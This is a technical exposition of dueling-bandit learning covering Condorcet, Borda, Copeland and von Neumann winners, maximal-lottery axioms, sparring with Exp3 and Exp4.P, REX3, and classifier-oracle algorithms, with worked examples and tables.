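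A more basic weakness of the Borda winner is that it can differ from the Condorcet winner. Suppose X beats both Y and Z by 0.1, and Y beats Z by 0.9. X is the Condorcet winner, but Y has the higher Borda score because of its large margin over Z. Choosing Y makes sense if the opponents really are random, but less sense if Z is a bad option that nobody would use.

### The top cycle and other sets of winners

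Ramamohan, Rajkumar and Agarwal, in *Dueling Bandits*, aim for a set of acceptable options instead of one. They take several definitions from voting theory, all of which use only the direction of each majority:

- The top cycle is the smallest set whose members all beat every option outside it.
- The uncovered set drops an option if some other option beats it and also beats everything that it beats.
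- The Banks set collects the best option of every cycle-free group that cannot grow without creating a cycle.

The top cycle, the uncovered set and the Banks set always exist, and each contains only the Condorcet winner when there is one. The Banks set lies inside the uncovered set, which lies inside the top cycle. A round has zero regret if both chosen options belong to the target set. Each set has an algorithm whose regret grows like log T when no two options tie.

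Such a target suits an application that only needs to avoid clearly inferior options. Its usefulness depends on how many options it excludes, and the top cycle may exclude none. *Reinforcement learning from comparisons* (2013) notes that in completely random tournaments the top cycle contains every option, whereas the support of the equilibrium contains only half of them. (That equilibrium, like Kreweras's version of the maximal lottery, counts every win equally.)

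Each logarithmic rate applies to a different kind of regret. The next table shows the regret from playing one option against itself for 1,000 rounds in the running example. There, A beats B by 0.2, B beats C by 0.4 and C beats A by 0.6.

| Option played | Copeland regret | Top-cycle regret | Borda regret | Dueling regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 150 | 600 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 |

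Each option beats exactly one other, so all three are Copeland winners and belong to the top cycle. A learner can have zero Copeland regret while playing an option that loses four duels in five to a known rival. Fast convergence to a Copeland winner is useful only if losing to that rival does not matter.

### Adding a copy of an option

Dudík and colleagues object that the Copeland and Borda winners can change when someone adds an exact copy of an existing option. Copies are common in practice. A large policy class may contain many policies that behave identically, and *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* points out that developers can easily add many near-identical versions of a language model to a leaderboard.

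In their example, X always beats Y, Y always beats Z, and Z always beats X, while all three beat every remaining option. Let there be five remaining options. X, Y and Z then have six wins each and are joint Copeland winners. After we add a copy of X, which ties with the original, the scores depend on how we treat ties (leaving out an option's tie with itself):

| Option | Wins | Wins plus ties | Wins minus losses |
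|---|---|---|---|
| X and its copy | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Z | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Adding a copy of X gives Z another win, because Z beats both X and the copy, and gives Y another loss. Y is no longer a Copeland winner under any of the three scores, even though it still beats Z every time. The von Neumann winner originally gave X, Y and Z a probability of one third each. It still gives Y and Z one third each, and X and its copy can share the remaining third in any way.

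Borda scores have the same problem because a copy makes one kind of opponent more common. B and C tie for the highest Borda score in the running example. Adding a copy of A makes C the sole winner, while adding a copy of C makes B the sole winner. Somebody who controls the list of options could add copies to decide the result.

### When the targets choose different options

Dudík and colleagues also constructed a five-option matrix in which the von Neumann winner excludes the option that both other methods choose. Each entry in the first five columns is the row option's margin over the column option. The Borda scores count each option's duel against itself as half a win.

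| Option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Wins | Borda score | Weight in w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.95 | 2 | 0.455 | 1/3 |
| **2** | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.53 | 1/3 |
| **3** | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.53 | 1/3 |
| **4** | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.54 | 0 |
| **5** | 0.95 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.445 | 0 |

Option 4 has the most wins and the highest Borda score, but an equal mixture of options 1, 2 and 3 beats it by about 0.03 on average. Two of option 4's wins are narrow, the third is over the weakest option, and it loses heavily to option 1. Over 1,000 rounds, playing option 4 gives a dueling regret of 500, while playing the first three options equally often gives zero.

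Option 4 is still a reasonable choice for someone who must pick one option and keep it. Every option in the table loses to some other by at least 0.5, and option 4 never loses by more than that. The von Neumann winner is better only if the learner can vary its choice.

The tournament sets do not identify a single best option either. The top cycle contains all five options, including option 5, which loses to three of the others. The uncovered set contains options 1, 3 and 4. It excludes option 2 because option 4 beats option 2 and everything that option 2 beats. But option 2 beats option 3 by 0.5, while option 4 beats option 3 by only 0.2, and the von Neumann winner depends on this difference. If every win counted equally, the equilibrium would mix options 1, 3 and 4 instead.

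*The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint* (2023) shows that even when the equilibrium counts every win equally, its support may have no option in common with the Banks set. Ramamohan and colleagues give a 13-option tournament in which the Copeland and Banks sets do not overlap.

Such disagreements between the von Neumann and Copeland winners were very rare in the MSLR data. Zoghi and colleagues report how often two kinds of winner had at least one option in common, using the support to represent the von Neumann winner:

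| Winners compared | Matrices with an option in common |
|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Copeland | 99.94% |
| Von Neumann and Borda | 77.66% |
| Copeland and Borda | 51.49% |

The support contained every Copeland winner in 94.2% of the matrices, so Dudík and colleagues suggest that Copeland algorithms might speed up the search for a von Neumann winner. The Borda winner is much less useful here, since it fell outside the support in more than a fifth of the matrices.

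Despite this overlap, the Copeland winner is not a substitute for the von Neumann winner. In a three-way cycle at the top, the two targets agree perfectly by this measure, but a Copeland learner may still settle on a single option, as in the running example.

### The case from the axioms of voting theory

Voting theorists have a more general argument for the von Neumann winner, or maximal lottery. They list properties a fair method of choice should have and ask which methods have them all. Brandl and colleagues use two properties.

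Population-consistency requires that if two groups of voters would each accept the same lottery, the combined group should accept it too. Maximal lotteries have this property because the combined group's margins are a weighted average of the two groups' margins. If w has a non-negative average margin against b in each group, it also has one in the combined group.

Composition-consistency concerns variants of an option that all compare the same way with every other option. Adding variants must not change the other options' probabilities, and the variants must divide their joint probability in the same proportions as if they were the only options. Suppose we replace C, which has probability 1/6 in the running example, with three variants that have C's margins against A and B but beat each other in a cycle by equal margins. Each variant then gets 1/18, while A keeps 1/3 and B keeps 1/2. If one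 variant beats the other two instead, it gets the whole 1/6.

No method that avoids lotteries is population-consistent and also handles copies correctly. Borda's rule is the best-known population-consistent method, but it mishandles copies. Brandl and colleagues prove that, once lotteries are allowed, the maximal lottery is the only method with both properties. The proof assumes some mild conditions, for example that a single voter's preference between two options counts in favour of the option they prefer.

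The theorem also gives a reason to use the margins as they are. Fishburn's definition allowed transformations such as cubing every margin. Cubing still treats variants correctly, but the cube of an average is not the average of the cubes, so two groups may agree on a lottery that their union rejects. By contrast, random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and adopts that voter's favourite, is population-consistent but does not divide probability among variants as composition-consistency requires.

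Brandl and colleagues originally described an electorate only by the share of voters with each ranking. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, extend the result to electorates with a finite number of voters. They also find that the theorem needs an unlimited supply of possible options. With a fixed finite supply of five or more, some other methods satisfy both properties, and these can accept lotteries that are approximately but not exactly maximal.

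For a dueling bandit, the two properties are more useful than the uniqueness theorem. They protect the learner's target from arbitrary changes when it pools duels from different groups of users or when its list of options contains variants. Both properties follow from the matrix alone, so they hold even if individual users don't have consistent rankings. The uniqueness theorem is about voters who have rankings, and a dueling bandit need not involve voters at all.

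### Objections to deciding by lot

Brandl and colleagues defend maximal lotteries against the objection that they leave the outcome to chance. They reply that a maximal lottery randomises only when there is no Condorcet winner, so that whichever option is chosen, a majority prefers another. Random dictatorship leaves nearly every election to chance. They add that the probabilities can also serve as shares of time or of a budget, with no random draw. A search engine could use them as shares of its traffic.

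Researchers disagree about whether the public would accept maximal lotteries in real elections. Brandl and colleagues quote Rivest and Shen, who recommend the method for practical use, and Felsenthal and Machover, who think it entirely fair but want to consult the public first. Felsenthal and Machover mention that ancient Athenians were content to choose officials by lot. Acceptance matters less for a search engine, because its users rarely know which ranker produced their results.

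A more technical objection is that adding an option can help a losing one. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example in which two thirds of voters prefer the first of two alternatives, so the second has probability zero. Adding a third alternative creates a cycle of equal majorities and raises the second alternative's probability to 1/3. Likewise, in the running example, B always wins when only B and C are available, but C gets a weight of 1/6 once A is added.

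Adding A can raise C's probability because C beats A, and so becomes useful once A is available. Any method that follows the majority when there are only two options must sometimes raise an option's probability when another is added. In a three-way cycle, each option has probability zero when paired only with the option that beats it. If adding the third option never raised a probability, all three would still have probability zero, but the probabilities must add up to one. Random dictatorship avoids this only by sometimes choosing the less popular of two options.

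The most serious practical objection is that an average over all users can hide a group that the winner serves badly. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* illustrates this with three language models and two groups of users. English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 1 to model 3, each by 0.6. Spanish speakers agree on the first two comparisons but prefer model 3 to model 1 by 0.6.

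When the share of users who speak English rises from 49% to 51%, the maximal lottery goes from choosing models 1 and 3 with probability almost one half each to always choosing model 1. This makes very little difference on average, since the old mixture would lose to model 1 by only about 0.01 at 51%. But Spanish speakers now always get model 1, which loses to model 3 in four comparisons out of five.

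The paper's remedy is a "robust lottery", which maximises the worst average margin across the groups. In this example, it gives model 1 a weight of 2/3 and model 2 a weight of 1/3. The lottery's worst win rate in either group is 40%, compared with 20% for model 1 alone. However, it loses to model 1 in the population as a whole, so it lacks the guarantee that defines a von Neumann winner.

The same thing happens with the LMArena votes, where the overall winner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, does noticeably worse with prompts in some languages. When the votes are separated by language, the robust lottery mixes Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. A service that knows each user's language can instead choose a different model for each language.

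## Sparring: two bandit algorithms played against each other

Sparring turns an ordinary bandit algorithm, which picks one option per round, into a dueling one. The learner runs two copies of the algorithm. The left copy picks one option in each duel, the right copy picks the other, and each receives a win or loss for its own option. Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014) proposed the method in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, as a heuristic for preferences without cycles. A year later, Dudík and colleagues proved that it keeps dueling regret low for any preferences.

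Each copy faces an opponent that is also learning, so an option's average reward can change over time. In the running example, a left copy that picks A gains 0.2 per round on average while the right copy picks B, but loses 0.6 once the right copy moves to C. Many bandit algorithms rely on each option having a fixed average reward, so sparring needs an adversarial bandit algorithm instead. Its regret guarantee holds for any sequence of rewards, even if an opponent who knows the algorithm sets them, as long as the opponent cannot see the current draw in advance.

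### Exp3, step by step

The standard adversarial bandit algorithm is Exp3, short for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation". Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe it in terms of losses between 0 and 1. In sparring, a copy has a loss of 1 if its option loses the duel and 0 if it wins. Exp3 starts with equal probabilities and repeats three steps:

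1. Draw an option from the current distribution p.
2. Estimate the loss of every option. The estimate for the drawn option is its loss divided by the probability of drawing it. The estimate for every other option is 0.
3. Add the estimates to a running total S(a) for each option a, and make the new probability of a proportional to e^(−ηS(a)). The number η is the learning rate.

The division in step 2 makes up for the rounds in which Exp3 did not draw the option. If an option has loss ℓ and probability p, its estimate is ℓ/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, which averages to ℓ. Exp3 therefore has an unbiased estimate for every option, although it observes only one. The estimates are noisy because an option with a small probability gets a very large estimate when it loses.

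With η = √(2 ln K / (KT)), the expected total loss of Exp3 exceeds that of any fixed option by at most √(2KT ln K). No algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a logarithmic factor, since Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi also show that every algorithm has a regret of at least √(KT)/20 on some problem. At least one of the K options is drawn no more than T/K times on average, too few to detect an advantage of about √(K/T). Missing an advantage of that size for T rounds adds about √(KT) to the regret.

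### Three rounds by hand

Suppose both copies run Exp3 on the running example, with a learning rate of 0.2 to make the changes easy to see. The last two columns show each copy's probabilities for A, B and C after the round.

| Round | Left draws | Right draws | Winner | Left copy | Right copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 1 | A | B | A | 33%, 33%, 33% | 39%, 22%, 39% |
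| 2 | A | C | C | 22%, 39%, 39% | 39%, 22%, 39% |
| 3 | C | B | C | 22%, 39%, 39% | 45%, 10%, 45% |

In round 1, the left copy wins and has no loss, so its probabilities stay the same. The right copy loses with B, which had a probability of 1/3, so B's estimated loss is 3. Its weight falls from 1 to e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives B a probability of 22%. In round 2, the left copy loses with A, and A's probability falls in the same way.

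In round 3, C beats B, which is an upset because B wins 70% of their duels. The right copy had only a 22% chance of drawing B, so the estimated loss is 4.6 instead of 3, and B's probability drops to 10%. This is the wrong direction, because B has the largest share of the von Neumann winner. At the formula's recommended learning rate for 1,000 rounds, about 0.027, a single result changes the probabilities much less. Round 1 would have lowered B's probability only from 33.3% to 31.6%.

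### Why two small regrets make a small dueling regret

Each copy's guarantee concerns its own external regret, its shortfall against the best fixed option given what the other copy played. To connect this with dueling regret, take any challenger k and write down each copy's shortfall against it:

- left copy: Σₜ P(k,bₜ) − Σₜ P(aₜ,bₜ)
- right copy: Σₜ P(k,aₜ) − Σₜ P(bₜ,aₜ)

Since P(bₜ,aₜ) = −P(aₜ,bₜ), the terms for the duels actually played cancel when we add the two lines. What remains is

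Σₜ [P(k,aₜ) + P(k,bₜ)],

which is twice the learner's regret against k. Now let k be the best challenger in hindsight. Neither copy's shortfall against this k can exceed its external regret, so

2 × dueling regret ≤ left external regret + right external regret.

For example, suppose the left copy always plays A and the right copy always plays C for 1,000 rounds. The right copy is playing the best reply to A, so its external regret is 0. The left copy loses 600 but would have won 400 with B, so its external regret is 1,000. The inequality then limits dueling regret to 500. The actual dueling regret is 300, because the best challenger to an equal mixture of A and C is C. The bound is not exact here because the best reply for the left copy is B, while the best reply for the right copy is C.

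In *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, Saha and Gaillard (2022) prove that the learner's expected regret against each fixed challenger equals half the sum of the two copies' expected shortfalls.

Exp3's regret bound doubles here because a win and a loss differ by 2 in the preference matrix. Sparring two copies therefore has an expected regret of at most 2√(2KT ln K) against any fixed option. In the running example, the bound is about 5,100 after a million rounds, compared with a regret of 67,000 for uniform random draws. After 1,000 rounds, the bound is 162, while uniform draws have a dueling regret of about 72. The guarantee is therefore useful only in long runs.

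### Contexts and policies

A search engine usually knows something about the user before it chooses a ranking, such as the query or the location. This information is the context, and a policy is a rule that picks an option for each context. Dudík and colleagues give the learner a finite set of policies, Π, and compare it with the best of them:

contextual dueling regret = max over π in Π of ½ Σₜ [Pₜ(π(xₜ),aₜ) + Pₜ(π(xₜ),bₜ)],

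where xₜ is the context in round t and π(xₜ) is the option that policy π picks for it.

We can define the best randomised choice by treating whole policies as options. The margin of one policy over another is the average margin between the options they pick, over random contexts and preferences. These margins form a skew-symmetric matrix with one row for each policy, so the minimax theorem applies as before. A contextual von Neumann winner is a distribution over policies that beats or ties every policy in Π on average.

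The earlier example of three language models with English-speaking and Spanish-speaking users shows that the winner depends on Π. English speakers rank model 1 first, while Spanish speakers prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, all with margins of 0.6. Suppose each group makes up half the users. If Π contains only the three policies that ignore language, always showing model 1 is a von Neumann winner, because it beats model 2 and ties with model 3 overall. If we add a policy that shows model 1 to English speakers and model 3 to Spanish speakers, always showing model 1 is no longer a winner, because the new policy beats it by 0.3. With all nine possible policies in Π, a winner shows model 1 to every English speaker and picks uniformly among the three models for each Spanish speaker.

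### Sparring Exp4.P

For this contextual problem, Dudík and colleagues spar two copies of Exp4.P, an algorithm that Beygelzimer, Langford and colleagues (2010) introduced in *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees*. Exp4.P keeps a weight for each policy instead of each option. In every round it does the following:

- It gives each option a probability based on the total weight of the policies that recommend it, and raises very small probabilities to a fixed minimum.
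- It draws an option and divides the reward by the option's probability, much as Exp3 does with losses.
- It credits the result to every policy that recommended the drawn option, so a single duel can inform it about thousands of policies.
- It adds a small bonus to each policy's weight. The bonus is larger if the policy recommends an option with a low probability, because the reward estimates for such options are less reliable.

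The minimum probability prevents good options from going untried. Beygelzimer and colleagues consider a simpler scheme that follows a policy chosen at random from those that could still be the best. With this scheme, if there are more than 2T policies and only one of them picks the good option, there is a more than 50% chance that the learner never tries that option in T rounds.

The bonus makes the guarantee hold with high probability and not just on average. The older Exp4 algorithm's noisy estimates can lead to occasional runs with very high regret, which an average can hide. Exp4.P has an external regret of at most 6√(KT ln(|Π|/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ, for rewards between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that ln(|Π|/δ) is at most KT and that one policy picks options uniformly at random. For rewards between −1 and +1, the 6 becomes 12.

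The proof for sparring has to deal with rewards that nobody observes, since only one duel takes place per round. Dudík and colleagues imagine that nature settles the outcome of every possible duel before the copies choose, and then reveals only one. Each copy thus has a definite reward for every option it could have picked. The argument can fail in four ways:

- Either copy may exceed its Exp4.P regret bound.
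- For either copy, the imagined outcomes of some policy may differ too much from the true margins. Azuma's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random errors, limits this difference to √(2T ln(4|Π|/δ)) for all policies at once.

If each failure has a probability of at most δ/4, all four bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Adding them, cancelling the observed outcomes and halving the result gives

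dueling regret ≤ 12√(KTΛ) + √(2TΛ), where Λ = ln(4|Π|/δ).

Dueling regret is therefore of order √(KT ln(|Π|/δ)), which depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm. With three options and ten contexts, there are 59,049 policies, and the logarithmic term Λ is about 17 for δ = 0.01. The average regret per round is then at most about 0.009 after 100 million rounds. Doubling the number of policies would add only 0.7 to Λ. Without contexts, each policy is a single option, and the bound is of order √(KT ln(K/δ)).

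The bound still holds if an adversary changes the preferences in every round. The cancellation needs only Pₜ(a,b) = −Pₜ(b,a) within each round, and Exp4.P already has to handle arbitrary rewards because each copy's rewards depend on the other copy's choices. As in the setting without contexts, the adversary must fix each round's preferences before seeing the draws, and regret is measured against a single policy for all T rounds.

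The main drawback is that Exp4.P needs time and memory proportional to the number of policies. This is manageable for thousands of policies but not for, say, all decision trees of a given size, which require methods that avoid listing every policy.

### From low regret to an approximate winner

With fixed preferences, sparring also produces a mixture that a developer can deploy. Let w̄ and ū be the averages of the left and right copies' distributions over all rounds, and let V be the left copy's average margin per round. If the copies' external regrets per round are at most e₁ and e₂, then for every option k

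P(k,ū) ≤ V + e₁ and P(k,w̄) ≤ −V + e₂.

The left inequality also holds if we draw k from ū. Since P(ū,ū) = 0, it follows that −V is at most e₁. Substituting this into the right inequality gives

P(k,w̄) ≤ e₁ + e₂ for every option k.

No option beats the left copy's average distribution, w̄, by more than e₁ + e₂, so w̄ is an approximate von Neumann winner. The same argument applies to policies. For Sparring Exp4.P, the error after m rounds is of order √(K ln(|Π|/δ)/m), so halving it takes four times as many duels. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (2026) credits this link between regret and average strategies to Freund and Schapire in 1999.

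Low dueling regret alone does not guarantee that w̄ is a good choice. Repeating the duels A–B, A–B and B–C gives almost no dueling regret, but the left side picks A two thirds of the time and B one third, and C beats that mixture by 0.27. The right side would therefore have done much better by always picking C. Sparring rules this out because each copy has low external regret separately.

### Why the last distribution may be a poor one

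It would be simpler to deploy the final distribution, but exponential weights can move away from the von Neumann winner. Suppose that both copies in the running example see the exact average margin of every option, so noise plays no part. Let p be the left copy's distribution and u the right copy's. We can measure how close p is to the winner w by Σₐ w(a) ln p(a), which is highest when p = w. One update changes this measure by

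η P(w,u) − ln Σₐ p(a) e^(ηP(a,u)).

The first term is zero because w ties with every option. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm is at least η P(p,u), so the left copy's closeness changes by at most −η P(p,u). By the same argument, the right copy's changes by at most −η P(u,p). These bounds sum to zero, so the combined closeness never increases, and it falls in every round unless both copies play w.

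The copies circle around w while drifting outwards. When the right copy favours B, the left copy moves towards A, then the right copy moves towards C, and so on. Their averages still approach w because the swings largely cancel. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes how this kind of learning drifts to extreme distributions even when the equilibrium uses every option. The problem remains when the updates are noisy. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that actual play in games such as rock-paper-scissors concentrates around deterministic choices if the learning rate stays fixed.

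Other algorithms do make the last distribution converge, but usually more slowly. *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that when each player sees only its own action and the outcome, the last distribution's error cannot in general shrink faster than T^(−1/4), compared with T^(−1/2) for the average. After a million rounds, T^(−1/4) is about 0.03 and T^(−1/2) is 0.001. This happens because a player close to equilibrium gives its opponent little to learn from. If the left copy played exactly w in the running example, the right copy would break even with all three options, so it could not tell which mixture to use.

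This limit does not apply to every dueling bandit algorithm, because the learner knows both picks and can show each side the other's. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* shows that the last distribution can reach the T^(−1/2) rate when players see each other's actions. Plain sparring does not use this information, so averaging is safer.

### The original heuristic and its missing proof

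Ailon and colleagues considered a narrower problem, in which every option has a hidden average utility between 0 and 1, and its margin over another option is the difference between their utilities. Such preferences cannot form a cycle, and the option with the highest utility is always a best choice. They aimed to match the log T regret of ordinary bandits with fixed rewards.

Two other methods, Doubler and MultiSBM, have proven regret bounds. Both are designed to keep a bandit algorithm from facing a constantly changing opponent. Doubler divides time into phases, each twice as long as the last. In each phase, one side learns while the other draws from the learning side's picks in the previous phase. This adds a factor of log T to logarithmic regret. MultiSBM runs a separate bandit algorithm for each possible left option and uses each round's right option as the next round's left option. This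 avoids the extra factor, so of the two, only MultiSBM has a regret bound of order log T.

Sparring had no such proof, yet it had the lowest regret in all 16 of their test scenarios, each with six options and up to 32,000 rounds. They conjectured that its regret is roughly the combined regret of its two algorithms, but thought this would be hard to prove because the two copies might get stuck together in a poor state. They also observed that sparring keeps the bounds of adversarial bandit algorithms when utilities change arbitrarily, but left out the details.

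The worry about fixed preferences was justified for some popular algorithms. *Tsallis-INF* (2018) shows in experiments that UCB and Thompson sampling, two standard algorithms for fixed rewards, can have almost linear regret in the kind of environment that sparring creates, and gives an algorithm that avoids this. Saha and Gaillard later used that algorithm to prove that sparring has logarithmic regret whenever a Condorcet winner exists. The conjecture therefore holds for some algorithms but not all.

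### REX3: one set of weights for both sides

Sparring wastes some information, because each copy learns only about the option it picked. *A Relative Exponential Weighing Algorithm for Adversarial Utility-based Dueling Bandits* (Gajane, Urvoy and Clérot, 2015) introduces REX3, an algorithm that uses a single set of weights. It draws both options independently from the same distribution, then raises the winner's weight and lowers the loser's. Each change is larger if the option had a small probability of being drawn.

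REX3 estimates how much better an option is than a random draw from the algorithm's current distribution. It receives only comparisons, so it cannot estimate the option's utility itself, but the relative estimate is enough to find the best option. Gajane and colleagues prove an expected regret of order √(KT ln K) for utilities that may change in every round. Their analysis assumes the feedback is the difference between the two options' utilities.

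There is also a lower bound of order √(KT), proved by using a dueling algorithm to solve an ordinary bandit problem. Each time the algorithm picks a pair, the learner pulls both arms in turn and gives the algorithm the difference between their rewards. If dueling regret could be much smaller than √(KT), ordinary bandit regret could be too, which is impossible. The bound also applies to learners that allow cyclic preferences, because they must handle preferences based on utilities as a special case.

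The theorem for REX3 does not cover cyclic preferences, but the algorithm's estimate for each option is still meaningful without utilities. For a general preference matrix, the estimate's average value is the option's margin over the current distribution, and these margins add up to the expected dueling regret against that option. The main steps of the proof therefore carry over to cyclic preferences.

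In experiments with search rankers, REX3 had lower regret than sparring with Exp3 on every dataset. Algorithms that rely on fixed preferences and a single best option had lower regret than REX3 in long runs, because REX3 never stops exploring. The table compares the assumptions behind the main results.

| Result | Preferences | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Sparring, Ailon and colleagues | Fixed utilities | Conjecture only |
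| REX3, Gajane and colleagues | Utilities that may change every round | √(KT ln K), expected |
| Sparring Exp4.P, Dudík and colleagues | Any, including cycles and changes, with contexts | √(KT ln(\|Π\|/δ)), with probability 1 − δ |
| Sparring, Saha and Gaillard | Any, including cycles and changes | √(KT), expected, against each fixed option |
| Sparring, Saha and Gaillard | Fixed, with a Condorcet winner | K log T divided by the smallest margin, expected |

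## Very large policy classes: finding the winner through a classifier

Sparring Exp4.P keeps a weight for every policy, so it can't be used with many of the policy classes used in machine learning. For example, a decision tree might ask three yes-or-no questions in a row, each chosen from a list of 100, and then pick one of five options. Each tree has seven questions and eight endpoints, so there are about 4 × 10¹⁹ possible trees. The regret bound remains useful because it depends on the logarithm of that number, which is only 45, but no computer can store that many weights.

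Dudík and colleagues propose two algorithms, SparringFPL and ProjectedGD, that search the class by training classifiers, without listing every policy. Both have regret of order T^(2/3) instead of √T. The learner explores for m rounds, uses the data to compute an approximate von Neumann winner Ŵ (a distribution over policies), and then draws both picks from Ŵ. The guarantees require contexts and preferences to come from one fixed distribution, so they do not cover an adversary who changes the preferences.

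### One set of random duels for every pair of policies

During exploration, the learner draws both options uniformly at random, ignoring the context. In round i, it sees context xᵢ, duels aᵢ against bᵢ, and observes the outcome rᵢ, which is +1 or −1. It then fills in a K-by-K table P̂ᵢ, with K²rᵢ in the cell for aᵢ against bᵢ and 0 everywhere else.

In the running example, K² is 9. The learner draws A against B in one round out of nine, and A wins 60% of those duels. The average entry in that cell is therefore (0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 9)/9 = 0.2, which is the true margin. A single table is a very inaccurate estimate of the preference matrix, but the errors cancel over many rounds.

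To estimate the margin of policy π over policy ρ, the learner looks up what each would have picked in every exploration context and averages the matching cells:

M̂(π,ρ) = (1/m) Σᵢ P̂ᵢ(π(xᵢ), ρ(xᵢ)).

The same m duels serve every pair of policies. Dudík and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the estimated margins are within ε′ of the true ones at once, where ε′ is of order

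K √(ln(|Π|/δ)/m).

The number of policies enters only through its logarithm because the chance of a large error in any one estimate falls exponentially with m. The factor K comes from the noise, because a cell that contains ±K² with probability 1/K² has a standard deviation of about K.

If Ŵ comes within ε of the best margin that any mixture can guarantee in the estimated game, then no policy beats Ŵ by more than 2ε′ + ε in the true game. One ε′ allows for estimates that make Ŵ look better than it is, and the other for estimates that make the true winner look worse.

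Since exploration does not depend on earlier results, a company can collect all the duels before doing any computation. Dudík and colleagues point out that large industrial systems often cannot feed results back into exploration as they arrive. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) criticises their estimate for "plug-in bias", the error that comes from using an estimated matrix in place of the true one. Under uniform exploration the estimate of every cell is right on average, so the objection probably matters more for existing data, where nobody controlled the choice of duels.

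### Shrinking the game

The estimated game still has a row and a column for every policy, but it depends only on what the policies do in the contexts of the m exploration rounds. Dudík and colleagues therefore describe each policy by a vector of mK numbers, one for each of the K options in each round. In each round, the entry for the option the policy picks is 1/√m, and the others are 0. With two exploration rounds and options A, B and C, a policy that picks A in the first context and C in the second becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1)/√2.

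Placing the tables P̂ᵢ along the diagonal of an mK-by-mK matrix B, with zeros elsewhere, gives

v_πᵀ B v_ρ = M̂(π,ρ),

where v_π and v_ρ are the two policies' vectors. The huge game is now a game on a matrix with only m non-zero entries.

A distribution over policies can be written as a weighted average of the policies' vectors, which records how often the mixture picks each option in each context. The set of all such averages is the policy hull. It does not contain every possible table of probabilities, since a decision tree that asks only three questions cannot treat thousands of contexts independently. An algorithm must therefore stay inside the hull without having a list of the policy vectors at its corners.

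Both algorithms do this with a classification oracle, which takes a loss for every option in every exploration context and returns the policy with the lowest total loss. This is classifier training with the contexts as examples, the options as labels, and a separate penalty for each possible mistake. The oracle can also find the best reply to a mixture if the learner sets each option's loss to minus its estimated margin over that mixture.

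Dudík and colleagues call the oracle an idealisation, as ordinary training programs do not always find the policy with the lowest loss. They hope such programs will work well enough in practice.

### SparringFPL: perturbed leaders

SparringFPL simulates two players competing on the exploration data, without any new duels. Each player uses Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, an algorithm that Kalai and Vempala published in 2003. The algorithm adds random noise to the losses, then picks the policy that would have done best against the opponent's past policies. Without the noise, the choices would be predictable, and tiny changes in the total losses could make a player switch back and forth between policies.

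Once common factors cancel, each of the N steps works as follows:

1. For each exploration round i, count how many of the column player's earlier policies pick bᵢ in context xᵢ. The row player's cost for aᵢ is −rᵢ times this count, and its cost for every other option is 0.
2. Add an independent random number between 0 and √(mN/2) to each of the mK costs. The oracle's cheapest policy is the row player's choice.
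3. Choose the column player's policy in the same way, except that bᵢ costs +rᵢ times the number of the row player's earlier policies that pick aᵢ.

If aᵢ won its duel, the row player favours policies that pick aᵢ in that context, more strongly the more often the column player has picked bᵢ there. After the last step, Ŵ gives equal probability to each of the row player's N policies. This average is close to an equilibrium because both players have low regret, as in ordinary sparring.

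The required number of steps is of order (K⁴/ε²)(m + ln(1/δ)). It grows with m because a longer vector of costs needs more noise, which takes longer to average out.

### ProjectedGD: gradient steps against a best reply

ProjectedGD has only one learning player. It keeps a mixture w, stored as a point in the policy hull, and improves it against the most damaging opponent:

1. Use the oracle to find the policy u that does best against w.
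2. Move w a small step in the direction Bu. This raises the weight of options that did well against u in the data and lowers the weight of options that did badly.
3. The new point z will probably lie outside the hull, so replace it with a nearby point inside and continue from there.

The output is the average of all the mixtures w. It is safe because its margin against any fixed policy is the average of w's margins against that policy over the steps, and at each step w was compared with the policy against which it does worst.

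A separate loop finds a nearby point inside the hull. It starts at v = w and uses the oracle to find the policy s that lies furthest in the direction from v towards z. It then moves v a small fraction of the way towards s and repeats. Each v is a mixture of policies, so it stays inside the hull, and the average of the v's becomes the new w.

With N_out steps in the outer loop and N_in in the inner one, the error is at most

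2K²/√N_out + 4K²/√N_in.

Reaching an error of ε therefore takes on the order of K⁴/ε² steps in each loop. The inner loop runs in full at every outer step, so ProjectedGD makes on the order of K⁸/ε⁴ oracle calls, regardless of the number of policies. SparringFPL makes on the order of (K⁶/ε⁴) ln(|Π|/δ) calls, so ProjectedGD needs fewer if K² is well below ln(|Π|/δ). For both algorithms, the number of exploration rounds m must be on the order of (K²/ε²) ln(|Π|/δ).

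The table shows what this means for ε = 0.1 and a logarithm of 20, with constants dropped.

| Options | Exploration rounds | Calls, SparringFPL | Calls, ProjectedGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,000 | 13 million | 2.6 million |
| 5 | 50,000 | 3.1 billion | 3.9 billion |
| 10 | 200,000 | 200 billion | 1 trillion |

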